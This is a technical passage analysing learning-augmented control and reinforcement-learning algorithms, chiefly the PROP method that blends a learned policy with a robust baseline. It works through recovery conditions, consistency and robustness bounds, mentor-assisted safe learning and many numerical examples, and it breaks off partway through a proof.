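If a step's cost changes by at most L per unit of distance, the expected costs under two distributions differ by at most L times the order-1 distance between them. At a cost of 2 per degree, the expected costs of the two halls differ by at most 2, although the second hall has a 10% chance of costing 20 more.

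The condition itself concerns two distributions of state-action pairs, with an initial distance of at most r. Both systems then follow the baseline for k steps. For every such pair of distributions and every starting time, the condition requires that

distance after k steps ≤ s(k) × initial distance, where s(0) + s(1) + … + s(T−1) ≤ M,

and M must not depend on the horizon. Exponential fading, s(k) = cκᵏ with κ below 1, satisfies this with M = c/(1 − κ). Slower fading can be enough too. With s(k) = 1/(k+1)² the sum stays below 1.65, but with s(k) = 1/(k+1) it passes 7 within 1,000 steps and keeps growing.

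Li and colleagues get from one deviation to the total cost through a chain of intermediate policies. The first follows the baseline throughout, the next follows the algorithm for one step and then the baseline, the next follows the algorithm for two steps, and so on. Neighbours in the chain differ in only one action, taken in the same state. The condition limits what that difference can cost, and adding up the whole chain gives, for order 1,

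J(algorithm) ≤ J(baseline) + L × M × (sum of the expected deviations over all steps).

Each deviation is the distance between the agent's action and the action the baseline would take in the agent's state, so the agent can compute it without the baseline's path. Algorithms that keep the learned action close to the baseline's directly control the sum of these deviations.

Li and colleagues set the radius r to γ, which can be too small. They call γ the diameter of the action space but define it as the largest size of any action. If actions range from −1 to 1, γ is 1, but two actions can be 2 apart. For the proof to cover every possible deviation, r may need to be as large as 2γ.

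### The condition for single runs

Yang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior*, need a version that applies to individual runs, because their algorithm bounds cost at every step of every episode. They describe the randomness as a sequence of transition functions, drawn at random, each of which maps a state and an action to one next state. Two copies of the system start in different states, face the same sequence of functions and both follow the baseline. The baseline has the telescoping property if, k steps later,

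distance between the two states ≤ p(k) × initial distance between them, with p(0) = 1.

The property must hold for every sequence that can occur. It covers only states, so Yang and colleagues also assume the baseline is Lipschitz continuous, meaning its action changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in state. They assume the costs and transition functions are Lipschitz continuous too.

| | Li and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
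|---|---|---|
| What must come together | Distributions of states and actions | States in two runs with the same luck |
| Starting points covered | Distributions at most r apart | Any two states |
| Sum over time | Bounded for every horizon | No requirement |
| Role in the algorithm | Used in the proof only | The algorithm needs p as an input |

The single-run version is stronger in its treatment of chance. For example, suppose a system has two states and a fair coin decides at each step whether they stay as they are or trade places. Two runs that start in different states and share the same coin tosses never meet, so p(k) is 1 for ever. Their distributions, however, are identical after one step, since each run is then equally likely to be in either state. If one state costs more than the other, a deviation does not change the expected cost after that first step, but an unlucky run can still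 cost more than the baseline's run at every remaining step. (The result depends on how one writes the randomness. If each coin toss instead sent both runs to the same state, the transition probabilities would be unchanged and the runs would meet at once.)

The distribution version is stronger because it requires a bounded sum. A perturbation function p that never decreases satisfies the telescoping property, and the algorithm still works over a finite episode. However, the effect of a deviation can grow with the length of the episode. If p has a bounded sum, the single-run version implies the distribution version, with s(k) = (1 + L_π) × L_f × p(k−1) for k ≥ 1, where L_π and L_f are the Lipschitz constants of the baseline and of the transitions.

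Yang and colleagues assume that the agent knows p and all the Lipschitz constants, or at least upper bounds on them. Overestimates are safe, but they leave the agent less room to follow the learned policy. No algorithm can guarantee a cost limit at every step without some knowledge of the system.

### A system with one number as its state

Consider a system without disturbances whose next state is 1.2x + u, where x is the current state and u is the action. With u = 0, the state grows by 20% per step. The baseline policy u = −0.7x instead halves the state at each step. Suppose the cost of a step changes by at most the change in state plus the change in action.

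An agent that departs from the baseline's action by d, once, pays up to d more in that step. The next state is then off by d and the baseline's response to it by 0.7d, which adds up to 1.7d. After that, the effect halves at every step:

d + 1.7d × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = d + 3.4d = 4.4d.

A deviation of 0.5 therefore adds at most 2.2 to the total cost, however long the system runs. If the agent deviates by 0.1 at each of 1,000 steps, the added cost is at most 440. If its deviations shrink fast enough to add up to 1, the added cost is at most 4.4 over any horizon.

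The general formula gives a slightly larger weight because Yang and colleagues use a single constant L_f for changes in both state and action. Here L_f has to be 1.2, so the weight is 1 + 1.7 × 1.2 × 2 = 5.08 instead of 4.4. If we knew only that differences do not grow, so that p(k) = 1, the weight on a first-step deviation in a 100-step episode would be 1 + 2.04 × 99, or about 203.

These figures assume that the baseline's action can be any size. Suppose instead that every action must lie between −1 and 1. The strongest possible correction takes a state x to 1.2x − 1, which is larger than x whenever x is above 5, so no policy can bring such a state back. Below 5, recovery is possible but can be slow. From 4.99, the capped baseline takes 33 steps to get below 1.43, where the cap no longer affects its action. Bad advice can push the system past 5 in four steps. If the agent starts at 0 and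 follows advice to play +1 each time, its next states are 1, 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37.

The recovery condition now holds only in part of the state space. The radius r does not solve this problem, because it limits how far apart the two distributions are but not where they lie. Under the capped baseline, the gap between states of 6 and 6.01 grows by 20% per step, so the condition fails for every r above zero if the state space includes them. One must first show that the agent stays in a region where the baseline can recover, which is easy here for small deviations. If the agent starts at 0 and always acts within 0.4 of the baseline's action, the state stays within 0.8 of zero. The required action is then at most 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.4 = 0.96, so the cap never takes effect and the figure of 4.4 still applies.

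### Model predictive control

Li and colleagues prove the condition for model predictive control in the linear systems with quadratic costs described earlier, and they let the matrices A, B, Q and R change over time. The controller plans over a window of coming steps as if there would be no disturbances. Their theorem requires that:

- the norms of Aₜ and Bₜ never exceed constants a and b, and the disturbances are bounded;
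- the weights on state and action in the cost lie between two positive constants, μ and ℓ;
- some controller can stabilise the system from every starting time, with a margin that does not shrink;
- the controller knows the matrices and costs for the whole window;
- the window is long enough.

The condition then holds for initial distances of any size, with

s(k) = C(1 + C)(a + b)κᵏ⁻¹.

A planner that looks only a few steps ahead reacts differently from one that plans to the end of the horizon, so its window must be long enough to keep the difference small. The difference shrinks in proportion to κ₀ raised to twice the window length, where κ₀ is the decay rate of the full-horizon planner. A window of ½ log(C³abκ₀/(κ − κ₀))/log(1/κ₀) steps is enough to reach a chosen decay rate κ between κ₀ and 1. With C = 2, a = 1.2, b = 1 and κ₀ = 0.5, that is 3 steps for κ = 0.6 and 5 steps for κ = 0.51.

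However, one cannot use the theorem's formulas for C and κ₀ as printed. In a system with A = 0.99, B = 0.01, and cost weights of 1, the action has almost no effect. Even the full-horizon planner shrinks the state by only about 1.4% per step, so about 65% of an initial difference remains after 30 steps. The formulas give κ₀ = 0.71 and C = 8.5, and with κ = 0.75 the theorem would allow only 2% to remain. The formula for κ₀ barely depends on the stabilising margin, which is tiny here and should push κ₀ towards 1. Exponential fading still follows from an earlier perturbation result on which the proof relies, but a user would have to compute the constants from the closed-loop matrices.

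The same theorem supplies a value for ROB, the bound on the baseline's own ratio of expectations, if the initial state is zero:

ROB ≤ 2ℓC²(1 + C²)(1 + a² + b²)/(μ(1 − κ)²).

The bound is loose. In the scalar system, with weights of 1 on the squares of state and action, a long-window planner converges to u = −0.79x, which multiplies the state by 0.41 at each step. With C = 1 and κ = 0.41, the bound is about 39, but under a constant disturbance the planner's cost is about 4.8 times the optimal cost. The planner's cost is higher than optimal because the optimal policy is computed with advance knowledge of the disturbance and cancels most of it.

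### Baselines with finitely many states

For finite MDPs, Li and colleagues give a condition that can be read off the baseline's transition matrix. If every state leads to every state, itself included, with probability at least q under the baseline, then

s(k) = 2κᵏ⁻¹, with κ = 1 − |S|q,

where |S| is the number of states. To see why, one can split each transition into two cases. With probability |S|q, the next state is a uniform draw from all states, and the current state has no influence on it. Otherwise the current state matters. Two runs can share the uniform draw, and once they have landed in the same state they can stay together. The chance that they are still apart therefore falls by a factor κ per step. The 2 is there because the distance counts differences in action as well as in state.

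| States | q | κ | Sum of s(k) over a long horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.9 | about 20 |
| 1,000 | 0.000001 | 0.999 | about 2,000 |

Both baselines satisfy the recovery condition, but it helps the second only a little. Over 500 steps, the second baseline's sum is 787, not far below the 1,000 the same formula would give without fading. Large models usually have many very unlikely transitions, so the smallest probability is often a poor summary.

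It can also be zero in a system that recovers perfectly. Full cooling in the toy server hall always leads to a normal hall, so the probability of a hot hall an hour later is zero and the theorem does not apply, even though any two runs reach the same state within an hour. Li and colleagues relax the requirement somewhat by letting all transitions become possible over a fixed number of steps, but this does not help here. The argument, however, needs only some next state that every current state can lead to. Let the overlap δ be the sum, over all next states, of the smallest probability with which any current state leads there. The proof then works with κ = 1 − δ, and full cooling has δ = 1.

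Other baselines have no overlap however long one waits. For example, if a baseline moves a machine back and forth between two positions, switching at every step, a deviation that delays it by one step leaves it permanently out of phase.

### When a deviation is permanent

The worst failures involve an absorbing state, which the system cannot leave. Suppose a machine costs 0.1 per step while it works and 1 per step once it is broken, and nobody can repair it. The baseline never breaks it. If a single deviation breaks it in the first step, every later step costs 0.9 more than under the baseline. The loss is about 89 over 100 steps and about 9,000 over 10,000. The distance between the two runs never shrinks, so the sum of the s(k) grows in proportion to T.

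Making deviations rarer does not solve this. Suppose the agent takes the damaging action with probability 1/T at each step, so it deviates once on average over the T-step horizon. If the baseline could recover, the extra loss would stay below a constant. Because it cannot, the machine is broken for 37% of the time on average, and the expected loss over 10,000 steps is about 3,300.

The recovery condition concerns agreement with the baseline, not the state of the machine. If the baseline itself breaks the machine with probability 0.01 per step, a run in which the machine is already broken and a run that follows the baseline will end up in the same broken state. The difference between them fades at a rate of κ = 0.99, and the expected loss from an early breakage is at most 90 over any horizon. The condition therefore holds even though the machine is certain to break eventually, and the baseline's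 poor quality can be seen only from ROB.

### Asking for help when mistakes are irreversible

An agent cannot learn by trial and error if it cannot recover from its errors. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) show this in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent does not know in advance which is which. They describe three kinds of assumption that avoid the problem: every error is recoverable, the agent has enough prior knowledge to avoid disaster, or it can get outside help. They also warn about results that compare the agent with a reference policy only in the states the agent has reached. By that measure, an agent in Hell does as well as the reference policy, because all actions there are equally good.

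Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study outside help in a simpler model than an MDP. In each round the agent sees a situation, described by n numbers, and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows the action they would take. Each action has a payoff, which is the probability of getting through the round without a catastrophe. The chance of getting through all T rounds is the product of the payoffs, and regret is the mentor's chance minus the agent's. The agent never observes the payoffs, since in reality one sees whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. The aim is for regret to approach zero as T grows, while the agent asks for help in a shrinking fraction of rounds.

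The central assumption, local generalisation, is that taking the mentor's action from a similar situation instead of the mentor's action for the current one changes the payoff by at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations. For example, advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should be nearly right for a 3.1 mm spot. The agent does not need to know L, but it must be able to tell how far the current situation is from those it has already asked about.

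This assumption is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues divide the interval from 0 to 1 into many sections, each with its own safe action, so the agent learns nothing about the other sections by asking the mentor in one. A wrong action is only slightly dangerous, but there are more sections than the agent can ask about, and the small risks add up. Suppose L = 1, the agent asks √T times and there are T^(3/4) sections. The agent's chance of survival is about 30% for T = 10,000 and 2% for T = 1,000,000, while the mentor always survives. In the worst case, the regret of any algorithm that asks in a vanishing fraction of rounds approaches 1.

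The positive result therefore also limits how complicated the mentor's policy can be. The agent knows a class of policies that contains the mentor's, and this class must have a finite VC dimension d. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of situations for which every way of assigning one of two actions to each situation matches some policy in the class. Rules of the form "act if the reading is above a threshold" have a VC dimension of 1. The situations must also come from distributions that are not too concentrated. If an adversary can choose the situations freely, the theorem instead requires a finite Littlestone dimension. This condition is stricter, since the Littlestone dimension is infinite even for threshold rules.

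The algorithm in the 2025 paper uses a standard learning algorithm that asks the mentor at random moments and predicts the mentor's action at all other times. Before the agent acts on a prediction, it looks for a past situation, within a distance ε of the current one, in which the mentor chose the same action. If there is none, it asks the mentor. The learning algorithm keeps the number of wrong predictions low, and the distance check keeps the risk added by each one below Lε. With one-dimensional situations and T = 1,000,000, the agent sets ε to 0.001 and asks at random about 31,600 times. If d, L and the unstated constants are all 1, it makes up to about 330 mistakes, each adding at most 0.001 to the risk, for a total of up to about 0.33. With T = 10¹², this total falls to about 0.02, so the guarantee does improve as T grows, but very slowly.

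The number of dimensions matters even more. The table shows how the two papers' bounds scale with T, leaving out constants and logarithms, with values for T = 1,000,000 in brackets.

| Dimensions | Regret, 2024 | Queries, 2024 | Regret, 2025 | Queries, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T^(−1/3) (0.01) | T^(5/6) (100,000) | T^(−1/4) (0.03) | T^(3/4) (31,600) |
| 10 | T^(−1/21) (0.52) | T^(41/42) (720,000) | T^(−1/22) (0.53) | T^(21/22) (534,000) |

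With ten dimensions, the agent would ask in more than half of the million rounds and still have no useful guarantee.

The 2024 paper left MDPs as an open problem, and Plaut and colleagues solved it a year later. They allow infinitely many states, irreversible transitions and no resets. The agent and the mentor start in the same state, and each is judged on the path it actually takes, so any reward the agent loses by ruining its own future counts against it. The algorithm is the same as before. Because the agent never observes payoffs, its behaviour satisfies the bound for every admissible payoff function at once, including functions that stand for transition probabilities in the MDP. A mistake can now reduce later reward by up to T, but the total of all mistakes is at most on the order of T^(−1/(2n+2)). Multiplying the two gives regret on the order of T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), the rate they report.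 With one dimension and T = 1,000,000, that is a loss of about 3% of the largest possible reward.

However, this regret is measured against the mentor. An agent that asked at every step would have no regret, so the result shows that the agent needs less and less help, not that it outperforms the mentor. If the baseline policy is a program, the agent can consult it at every step with almost no computation, so there is much less benefit in asking less often. To outperform the baseline, the agent has to know which deviations are safe. Plaut and colleagues discuss a 2019 result of this kind by Kosoy. If the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one, the agent can approach the optimal reward even though the mentor does not. The proof requires finitely many states and a finite list of possible environments.

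## Keeping the learned action close to the baseline action

*Beyond Black-Box Advice*, by Li and colleagues, introduced the Projection Pursuit policy (PROP), which keeps all deviations from the baseline small instead of trying to find out which ones are safe. It relies on the recovery condition to limit how much they worsen performance. With black-box advice, PROP needs only the actions that the two policies would take in the current state.

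### A projection that amounts to a weighted average

At each step, PROP does four things:

1. It asks the learned policy for an action ũ and the baseline for an action ū.
2. It measures the distance between them, η = ‖ũ − ū‖.
3. It sets the deviation budget to λη, where λ is the trust parameter.
4. Among all actions within that budget of ū, it plays the one nearest to ũ.

Suppose actions are points in a plane, with ū = (0, 0) and ũ = (3, 4). Then η is 5, and with λ = 0.2 the budget is 1. PROP plays (0.6, 0.8), a fifth of the way from the baseline's action to the learned one. The nearest point always lies on the line between the two actions, so the whole procedure reduces to

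u = λũ + (1 − λ)ū.

Under some distance measures, several points are equally near, and PROP then takes the one on the line. The projection matters more when the budget depends on something other than η, as with value advice.

The average must be an available action. If the actions are separate options, Li and colleagues treat the probabilities of choosing them as the action. In the toy server hall, PROP would therefore make a new random choice every hour, following the learned policy with probability λ.

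### The two theorems

Theorem 5.1 limits PROP's regret, J(PROP) − J*, to the smaller of two expressions:

O(ε) + O((1 − λ)γT) and O((ROB − 1 + λγ)T).

Here T is the horizon, γ is the size of the action set and ROB is the bound on the baseline's ratio of expectations. The total error of the advice is ε. At each step, one takes the largest error in the learned policy's Q-values and adds the largest error in its estimate of the lowest Q-value. Adding this up over all steps gives ε. Theorem 5.2 turns the regret into ratios, which makes PROP

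(1 + O((1 − λ)γ))-consistent and (ROB + O(λγ))-robust.

The consistency bound is 1 when λ = 1, and the robustness bound is ROB when λ = 0. For any λ in between, the regret bound grows in proportion to T even if the advice is perfect. Li and colleagues explain that a fixed λ keeps PROP away from the better policy at every step.

In the numerical bounds below, γ is the largest distance between two actions, which can be twice the γ that Li and colleagues define.

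### Proof of robustness

Under the recovery condition, an algorithm's cost exceeds the baseline's by at most LM times the sum of its expected deviations. Here, as before, L is the most that a step's cost can change per unit of distance, and M bounds the sum of the fading factors s(k). PROP's deviation at each step is λη, which is at most λγ, so over T steps

J(PROP) ≤ J(baseline) + LMλγT.

If the optimal cost J* is at least mT for some fixed m > 0, dividing by J* gives a ratio of at most ROB + LMλγ/m.

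Li and colleagues instead derive the ratio from the regret bound, which gives a looser result. Theorem 5.1 replaces the baseline's regret, which is at most (ROB − 1)J*, with O((ROB − 1)T). If the average optimal cost per step can be anywhere between 1 and 3, the hidden constant has to be 3. For ROB = 2 and λ = 0, dividing by the smallest possible J* then gives a ratio of 4 instead of 2. The direct division above avoids this looseness and proves the bound in Theorem 5.2.

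In the scalar system with next state 1.2x + u and baseline u = −0.7x, each unit of deviation adds at most 4.4 to the total cost. Suppose actions run from −0.25 to 0.25, so that γ = 0.5, and the system starts at 0. With λ = 0.2, PROP deviates by at most 0.1 per step, which adds at most 0.44 per step to the baseline's cost.

### Proof of consistency

The consistency proof adds up what PROP loses at each step by not choosing the action with the lowest Q-value. It starts from an identity that holds for every policy:

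regret = the sum over all steps of E[Q*(state, action played) − the lowest Q* in that state],

where Q* is the true Q-function. When one adds up the losses over all steps, the expected future costs in the Q-values cancel out, leaving the policy's total cost minus J*. In the toy server hall, full cooling loses 0.9 in the first hour, 1 in the second and 2 in the third. These add up to 3.9, which is exactly its cost of 9 minus the optimal cost of 5.1.

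PROP stops short of the learned action by (1 − λ)η. If the learned policy's Q-values change by at most L_Q per unit of action, then stopping short adds at most L_Q(1 − λ)γ to the loss in each step. Errors in the Q-values add at most ε over the whole run. Therefore

regret ≤ ε + L_Q(1 − λ)γT,

and with ε = 0 and J* ≥ mT the ratio is at most 1 + L_Q(1 − λ)γ/m.

This proof assumes that the learned policy chooses its actions by minimising estimated Q-values, even though PROP has no access to the estimates. A small change removes that assumption. If L_Q limits how quickly the true Q-function changes, PROP's loss at each step is at most the loss from the learned action plus L_Q(1 − λ)γ. This bound applies to any learned policy, including one whose supplier does not disclose how it works.

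Distance is a crude measure of loss when costs are not convex. Suppose the vehicle that must pass an obstacle meets one at every step. Passing on the left (action −1) costs 1, passing on the right (action 1) costs 1.1 and steering straight at it (action 0) costs 2, and the cost is linear between these points. If the learned policy goes left and the baseline goes right, PROP with λ = 0.5 steers straight at the obstacle. This costs twice as much as the learned policy and almost twice as much as the baseline, even though the advice is perfect. The result is consistent with the theorem, because L_Q = 1 and γ = 2 here, which gives a bound of exactly 2.

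The bound also needs L_Q to stay below a constant that does not depend on T, a condition Li and colleagues do not state explicitly. Suppose a furnace costs 1 per step while it is lit and 10 per step once it has gone out, and nobody can relight it. The learned policy keeps it lit, which is optimal, but the baseline lets it go out immediately. The baseline satisfies the recovery condition because any two runs agree after one step. But under PROP, the furnace stays lit at each step only with probability λ.

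| Policy over 1,000 steps | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Learned policy (optimal) | 1,000 |
| PROP with λ = 0.999 | 4,309 |
| PROP with λ = 0.9 | 9,910 |
| Baseline | 9,991 |

One wrong action here adds 9 to the cost of every remaining step, so L_Q grows with the horizon. The recovery condition does not prevent this, because it applies when the agent returns to the baseline. Consistency instead depends on whether the optimal policy can recover from the baseline's actions.

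### Both bounds in one system

To illustrate both bounds, suppose each step in the scalar system has cost 1 + |x − 0.1|. The baseline stays at 0, where the cost is 1.1 per step. The best policy moves to 0.1 and stays there, where the cost is 1. The table shows the long-run cost per step with perfect advice, which follows the best policy, and with bad advice, which is always the action −0.25.

| λ | Perfect advice | Bad advice | Proven limit with bad advice |
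|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 0.2 | 1.07 | 1.24 | 1.54 |
| 0.35 | 1.05 | 1.44 | 1.87 |
| 0.5 | 1.03 | grows without limit | none |
| 1 | 1.00 | grows without limit | none |

With perfect advice and λ = 0.2, the state settles at 0.033. At that state the learned action is 0.06 and the baseline action is −0.023, and PROP stops 0.067 short of the learned action. Near the target, each unit of shortfall adds 1 to the loss, so PROP loses 0.067 per step, as the table shows. It gets a third of the possible improvement and never more.

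With bad advice, the outcome changes abruptly when λ passes 0.357. Up to that value, the state stays where the baseline's full correction fits within the limit of 0.25. At λ = 0.5, the state falls below −0.357, the baseline reaches the limit, and the two suggested actions cancel out. From then on, the state grows by 20% per step. Theorem 5.2 does not cover this case because a capped baseline cannot recover from every state. The user therefore has to choose λ small enough to keep the system where the baseline can recover, but the formula ROB + O(λγ) does not show when λ is too large.

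### What the impossibility result covers

Theorem 5.3 gives a limit on how far a better proof could shrink the two error terms. It states that PROP with black-box advice cannot be both (1 + o((1 − λ)γ))-consistent and (ROB + o(λγ))-robust, where o(·) means negligible compared with the quantity in brackets. The proof asserts that suitable costs and Q-values exist but does not fully construct them.

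A problem with a single state shows why the result is true. Actions u range from −1 to 1, and each step has cost 1 + |u − 1|. The baseline always plays 0, with cost 2, while the best action, 1, has cost 1, so ROB is 2. If the learned policy plays 1, PROP plays λ and its ratio is 1 + (1 − λ). If the learned policy plays −1, PROP plays −λ and its ratio is 2 + λ. Both error terms appear in full, so no proof can remove either one.

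Li and colleagues pair the terms inconsistently. The introduction and the end of the proof pair consistency with o(λγ) and robustness with o((1 − λ)γ), but the theorem reverses the pairing. In the single-state problem with λ = 0.9, PROP's ratio exceeds 1 by 0.1 with perfect advice and exceeds ROB by 0.9 with bad advice. The theorem's pairing compares each excess with the matching term in Theorem 5.2, so only this pairing shows that those bounds are of the right order. The introduction's pairing compares 0.1 with 0.9 and 0.9 with 0.1, which does not settle whether either bound could be improved.

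The result also covers only PROP with a fixed λ. In the single-state problem, a simple algorithm that uses only the suggested actions and observed costs does better. It plays the learned action and the baseline's action once each, then keeps playing the one with the lower cost. Its total cost is T + 1 with good advice and 2T + 1 with bad advice. The optimal cost is T, so the ratios are 1 + 1/T and ROB + 1/T.

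In their abstract, Li and colleagues claim that value advice "provably improves what can be obtained solely with black-box advice". Theorem 5.3 supports this claim for their own black-box procedure, but not for black-box algorithms in general. In their conclusion, they list as a limitation that they did not analyze more general black-box procedures.

### What the bounds need

**Costs that change gradually.** The O(λγ) in the robustness bound omits the constant L, which can be large. In the toy server hall's worst environment, reduced cooling overheats a normal hall with probability 0.5, and each hot hour adds a penalty of 100. With λ = 0.5, PROP has an expected 0.44 hot hours and a cost of 50, compared with 9 for full cooling and 44 for tossing one coin at the start. With λ = 0.1, the cost is about 18, twice that of full cooling. The recovery condition does not explain these higher costs,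 since full cooling recovers within an hour. The cost rises with the heat penalty because L does. A user therefore needs an upper bound on L before choosing λ, and such a bound is hard to obtain if the environment can change.

If the action set is unbounded, γ is not finite and the budget λη has no upper limit. A learned policy whose actions grow with the state can then push the state further away, which raises η and allows a larger deviation at the next step. This is how the mixtures of two stable linear controllers became unstable. Limiting the actions removes the problem only if the baseline can still recover within the limits.

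Li and colleagues turn regret into a ratio by dividing by the optimal cost J*, which they treat as proportional to the horizon T. Their assumption that costs are positive does not ensure this. Suppose there is one state and each step costs 0.01 + |u − 0.01|. The baseline plays 0 and incurs a cost of 0.02 per step, so ROB is 2. If bad advice plays −1 and λ is 0.2, PROP incurs a cost of 0.22 per step, and its ratio is 22. Replacing both values of 0.01 with 0.001 leaves ROB at 2 but raises PROP's ratio to 202. Even smaller values can push the ratio above any proposed robustness bound. The missing condition is J* ≥ mT, with the same m > 0 for every MDP in the class.

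Often this condition is easy to check. In the toy server hall no hour costs less than 1, so m = 1. Quadratic costs can be zero, which violates even the positivity assumption, but Li and colleagues prove a useful lower bound for them in an appendix:

J* ≥ μ/(4(1 + a² + b²)) × (the sum of the squared disturbances),

where a and b limit the norms of the system matrices and μ is the smallest weight in the cost. With a = 1.2, b = 1, μ = 1 and disturbances of size 1, J* grows by at least 0.07 per step. If the disturbances die out, this bound stops growing, and so does the justification for dividing by T.

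### Stronger results with black-box advice

In the single-state problem, an agent can compare policies by trying each one, because a trial has no lasting effect. In a system with changing states, each trial affects the state in which the next one starts. Kim and Lavaei (2024), in *Online Bandit Nonlinear Control with Dynamic Batch Length and Adaptive Learning Rate*, show how to compare policies despite this. Their agent has a pool of controllers but does not know which stabilise the system. It cannot reset the system, and it observes only the states and the costs it incurs.

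The DBAR algorithm runs one controller at a time for a batch of steps. If the state grows beyond what a stabilising controller would allow, DBAR permanently discards the current controller. Otherwise, it uses the cost of the batch to adjust the probability of choosing that controller again. The batches become longer over time, which gives the effects of earlier controllers time to fade. When the state is large, DBAR also lowers its learning rate so that costs have less influence on the probabilities.

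Up to logarithmic factors, DBAR's regret against the best stabilising controller in the pool is of order T^(2/3), plus a term that is exponential in the number of destabilising controllers but shrinks as T grows. If the pool consists of a learned policy and a baseline that both stabilise the system, and J* ≥ mT, DBAR's ratio therefore approaches that of the better policy. No fixed λ between 0 and 1 can guarantee this for PROP. However, the convergence is slow. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret per step is about 0.05 for T = 10,000 and 0.01 for T = 1,000,000.

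Kim and Lavaei's conditions resemble the recovery condition for single runs. Under a stabilising controller, two runs with the same disturbances must converge, though the gaps between them need not have a bounded sum. The learned policy counts as a stabilising controller in the comparison only if it meets this requirement too. The agent has to know how quickly stabilising controllers bring the state down and how large the disturbances can be. A destabilising policy stays in control until the state fails the test, so the state can reach dangerous values early on even when the average cost is low. The result covers nonlinear systems whose next state varies gradually with the current state and action, which leaves out many MDPs.

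Other recent algorithms adjust trust at every step, but they use information that black-box advice in an MDP does not provide. Li (2025), in *Learning-Augmented Control*, considers forecasts of a system's future parameters. The true parameters become known later, so the controller can measure each forecast's error and update λ after a delay equal to its planning window. For linear quadratic control, the competitive ratio is at most

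1 + O(E/(E + √(T log T))) + o(1),

where E is the size of the forecast error. For T = 10,000, the fraction is about 0.09 if E is 30 and about 0.91 if E is 3,000. Unlike the earlier self-tuning result for these systems, the bound has no separate term for how much the disturbances and forecasts vary. A suggested action has no true value that the environment later reveals, so the same method does not work for black-box advice.

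For online optimisation, *Chasing Convex Functions with Long-term Constraints* (2024) proves that averaging the advice and a robust algorithm with a fixed weight gives bounded but sub-optimal consistency and robustness. Its algorithm CLIP, which chooses a new weight at every step, achieves the optimal trade-off with the same black-box advice. The algorithm in *Robust and learning-augmented algorithms for degradation-aware battery optimization* also changes the weight at every step, but it has to simulate the advice, so it cannot be used in MDPs with unknown transitions. Whether any black-box algorithm can approach the better of the two policies in general MDPs appears to be an open question.

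## Using the learned policy's value estimates to decide how far to trust it

With a fixed trust parameter λ, PROP stays between the two policies even after one of them has clearly done better. Value advice makes it possible to adjust trust during the run. The learned policy's Q-estimates imply how much each step should cost, so PROP can compare them with the costs it actually pays and reduce its deviation budget when the costs are too high. (*Can Q-learning be Improved with Advice?* (2022) uses predictions of the Q-function for a different purpose, to help an agent learn faster.)

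### The temporal-difference error

Let Q̃ₜ be the learned policy's estimate of the Q-function at step t, and Ṽₜ(x) the smallest value of that estimate in state x. The temporal-difference error is

δₜ = cₜ₋₁(xₜ₋₁, uₜ₋₁) + Ṽₜ(xₜ) − Q̃ₜ₋₁(xₜ₋₁, uₜ₋₁).

This error is the cost just incurred plus the estimated future cost, minus the earlier estimate of their sum. A positive error means the step turned out worse than estimated.

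In the toy server hall, the estimate for reduced cooling in the first hour is 5.1. If the hall stays normal, the estimate for the remaining two hours is 3, so the error is 1 + 3 − 5.1 = −1.1. If the hall turns hot, that estimate is 14 and the error is 9.9. In the training environment these outcomes have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, so the average error is zero. After the operator adds servers, each outcome has probability 0.5 and the average error rises to 4.4. But the operator cannot tell from one error of 9.9 whether the estimates are out of date or the hall turned hot by bad luck.

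Averaging over all possible next states would remove the effect of luck, but this requires knowing the transition probabilities. Li and colleagues therefore use only the next state that PROP observes.

### The budget rule

PROP with value advice projects the learned action in the same way as before, but sets the deviation budget to

Rₜ = [ηₜ − (β/L_Q) × (δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₜ)]⁺,

where []⁺ replaces a negative number by zero. As before, ηₜ is the distance between the learned action and the baseline's. L_Q is the most that the Q-estimate can change per unit of action, so dividing by it turns a cost into a distance. The parameter β controls how strongly the budget reacts to errors.

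Suppose the baseline's action is (0, 0), the learned action is (3, 4), β is 1 and L_Q is 2. If the accumulated error is 4, the budget is 5 − 2 = 3, and PROP goes three fifths of the way to the learned action. If the error is 10, the budget is zero and PROP plays the baseline's action. If the error is −4, the budget is 7, but PROP still stops at the learned action, which is 5 away. At the first step there are no errors, so PROP starts by following the learned policy completely.

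As long as PROP keeps following the learned policy, most of the terms in the sum cancel, leaving

δ₁ + … + δₜ = cost paid so far + Ṽₜ(xₜ) − Ṽ₀(x₀).

The budget therefore depends on whether the original estimate of the total cost still looks right.

With value advice, PROP could also play the action with the lowest estimated cost within the budget, instead of projecting, which means playing the action within the budget that is nearest to the learned one. In the obstacle example, where the baseline passes on the right and the learned policy on the left, a half-size budget allows everything from steering straight at the obstacle to passing on the right. Projection would then lead to a collision, which PROP would avoid by choosing the action with the lowest estimated cost and passing on the right. Li and colleagues note that their consistency bound also holds for this version, but they prefer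 projection because it needs much less computation when the estimates are not convex.

### Theorem 5.4 and its proof

Theorem 5.4 states that for some β > 0, PROP with value advice is 1-consistent and (ROB + o(1))-robust, where the o(1) term vanishes as the horizon T grows. This would be close to the best of both policies, which PROP with a fixed λ cannot achieve. Wierman, one of the paper's authors, gives the theorem with β = 1 in the talk *Learning-Augmented Algorithms for MDPs*. The slides also extend the impossibility result to every projection-based algorithm with black-box advice, which is more than the paper's proof covers.

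The proof links the errors PROP can observe to the losses it cannot. Two estimation errors matter:

- vₜ = Ṽₜ(xₜ) − Vₜ*(xₜ), the error in the estimate of the lowest possible future cost;
- aₜ = Q̃ₜ(xₜ, uₜ) − Qₜ*(xₜ, uₜ), the error in the estimate for the action PROP plays.

On average over the random next state, δₜ equals vₜ − aₜ₋₁. If PROP plays the learned action, the loss at step t, measured by the true Q-function, is vₜ − aₜ. Adding up the losses from step 0 to step t gives, on average,

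total loss = v₀ + (δ₁ + … + δₜ) − aₜ.

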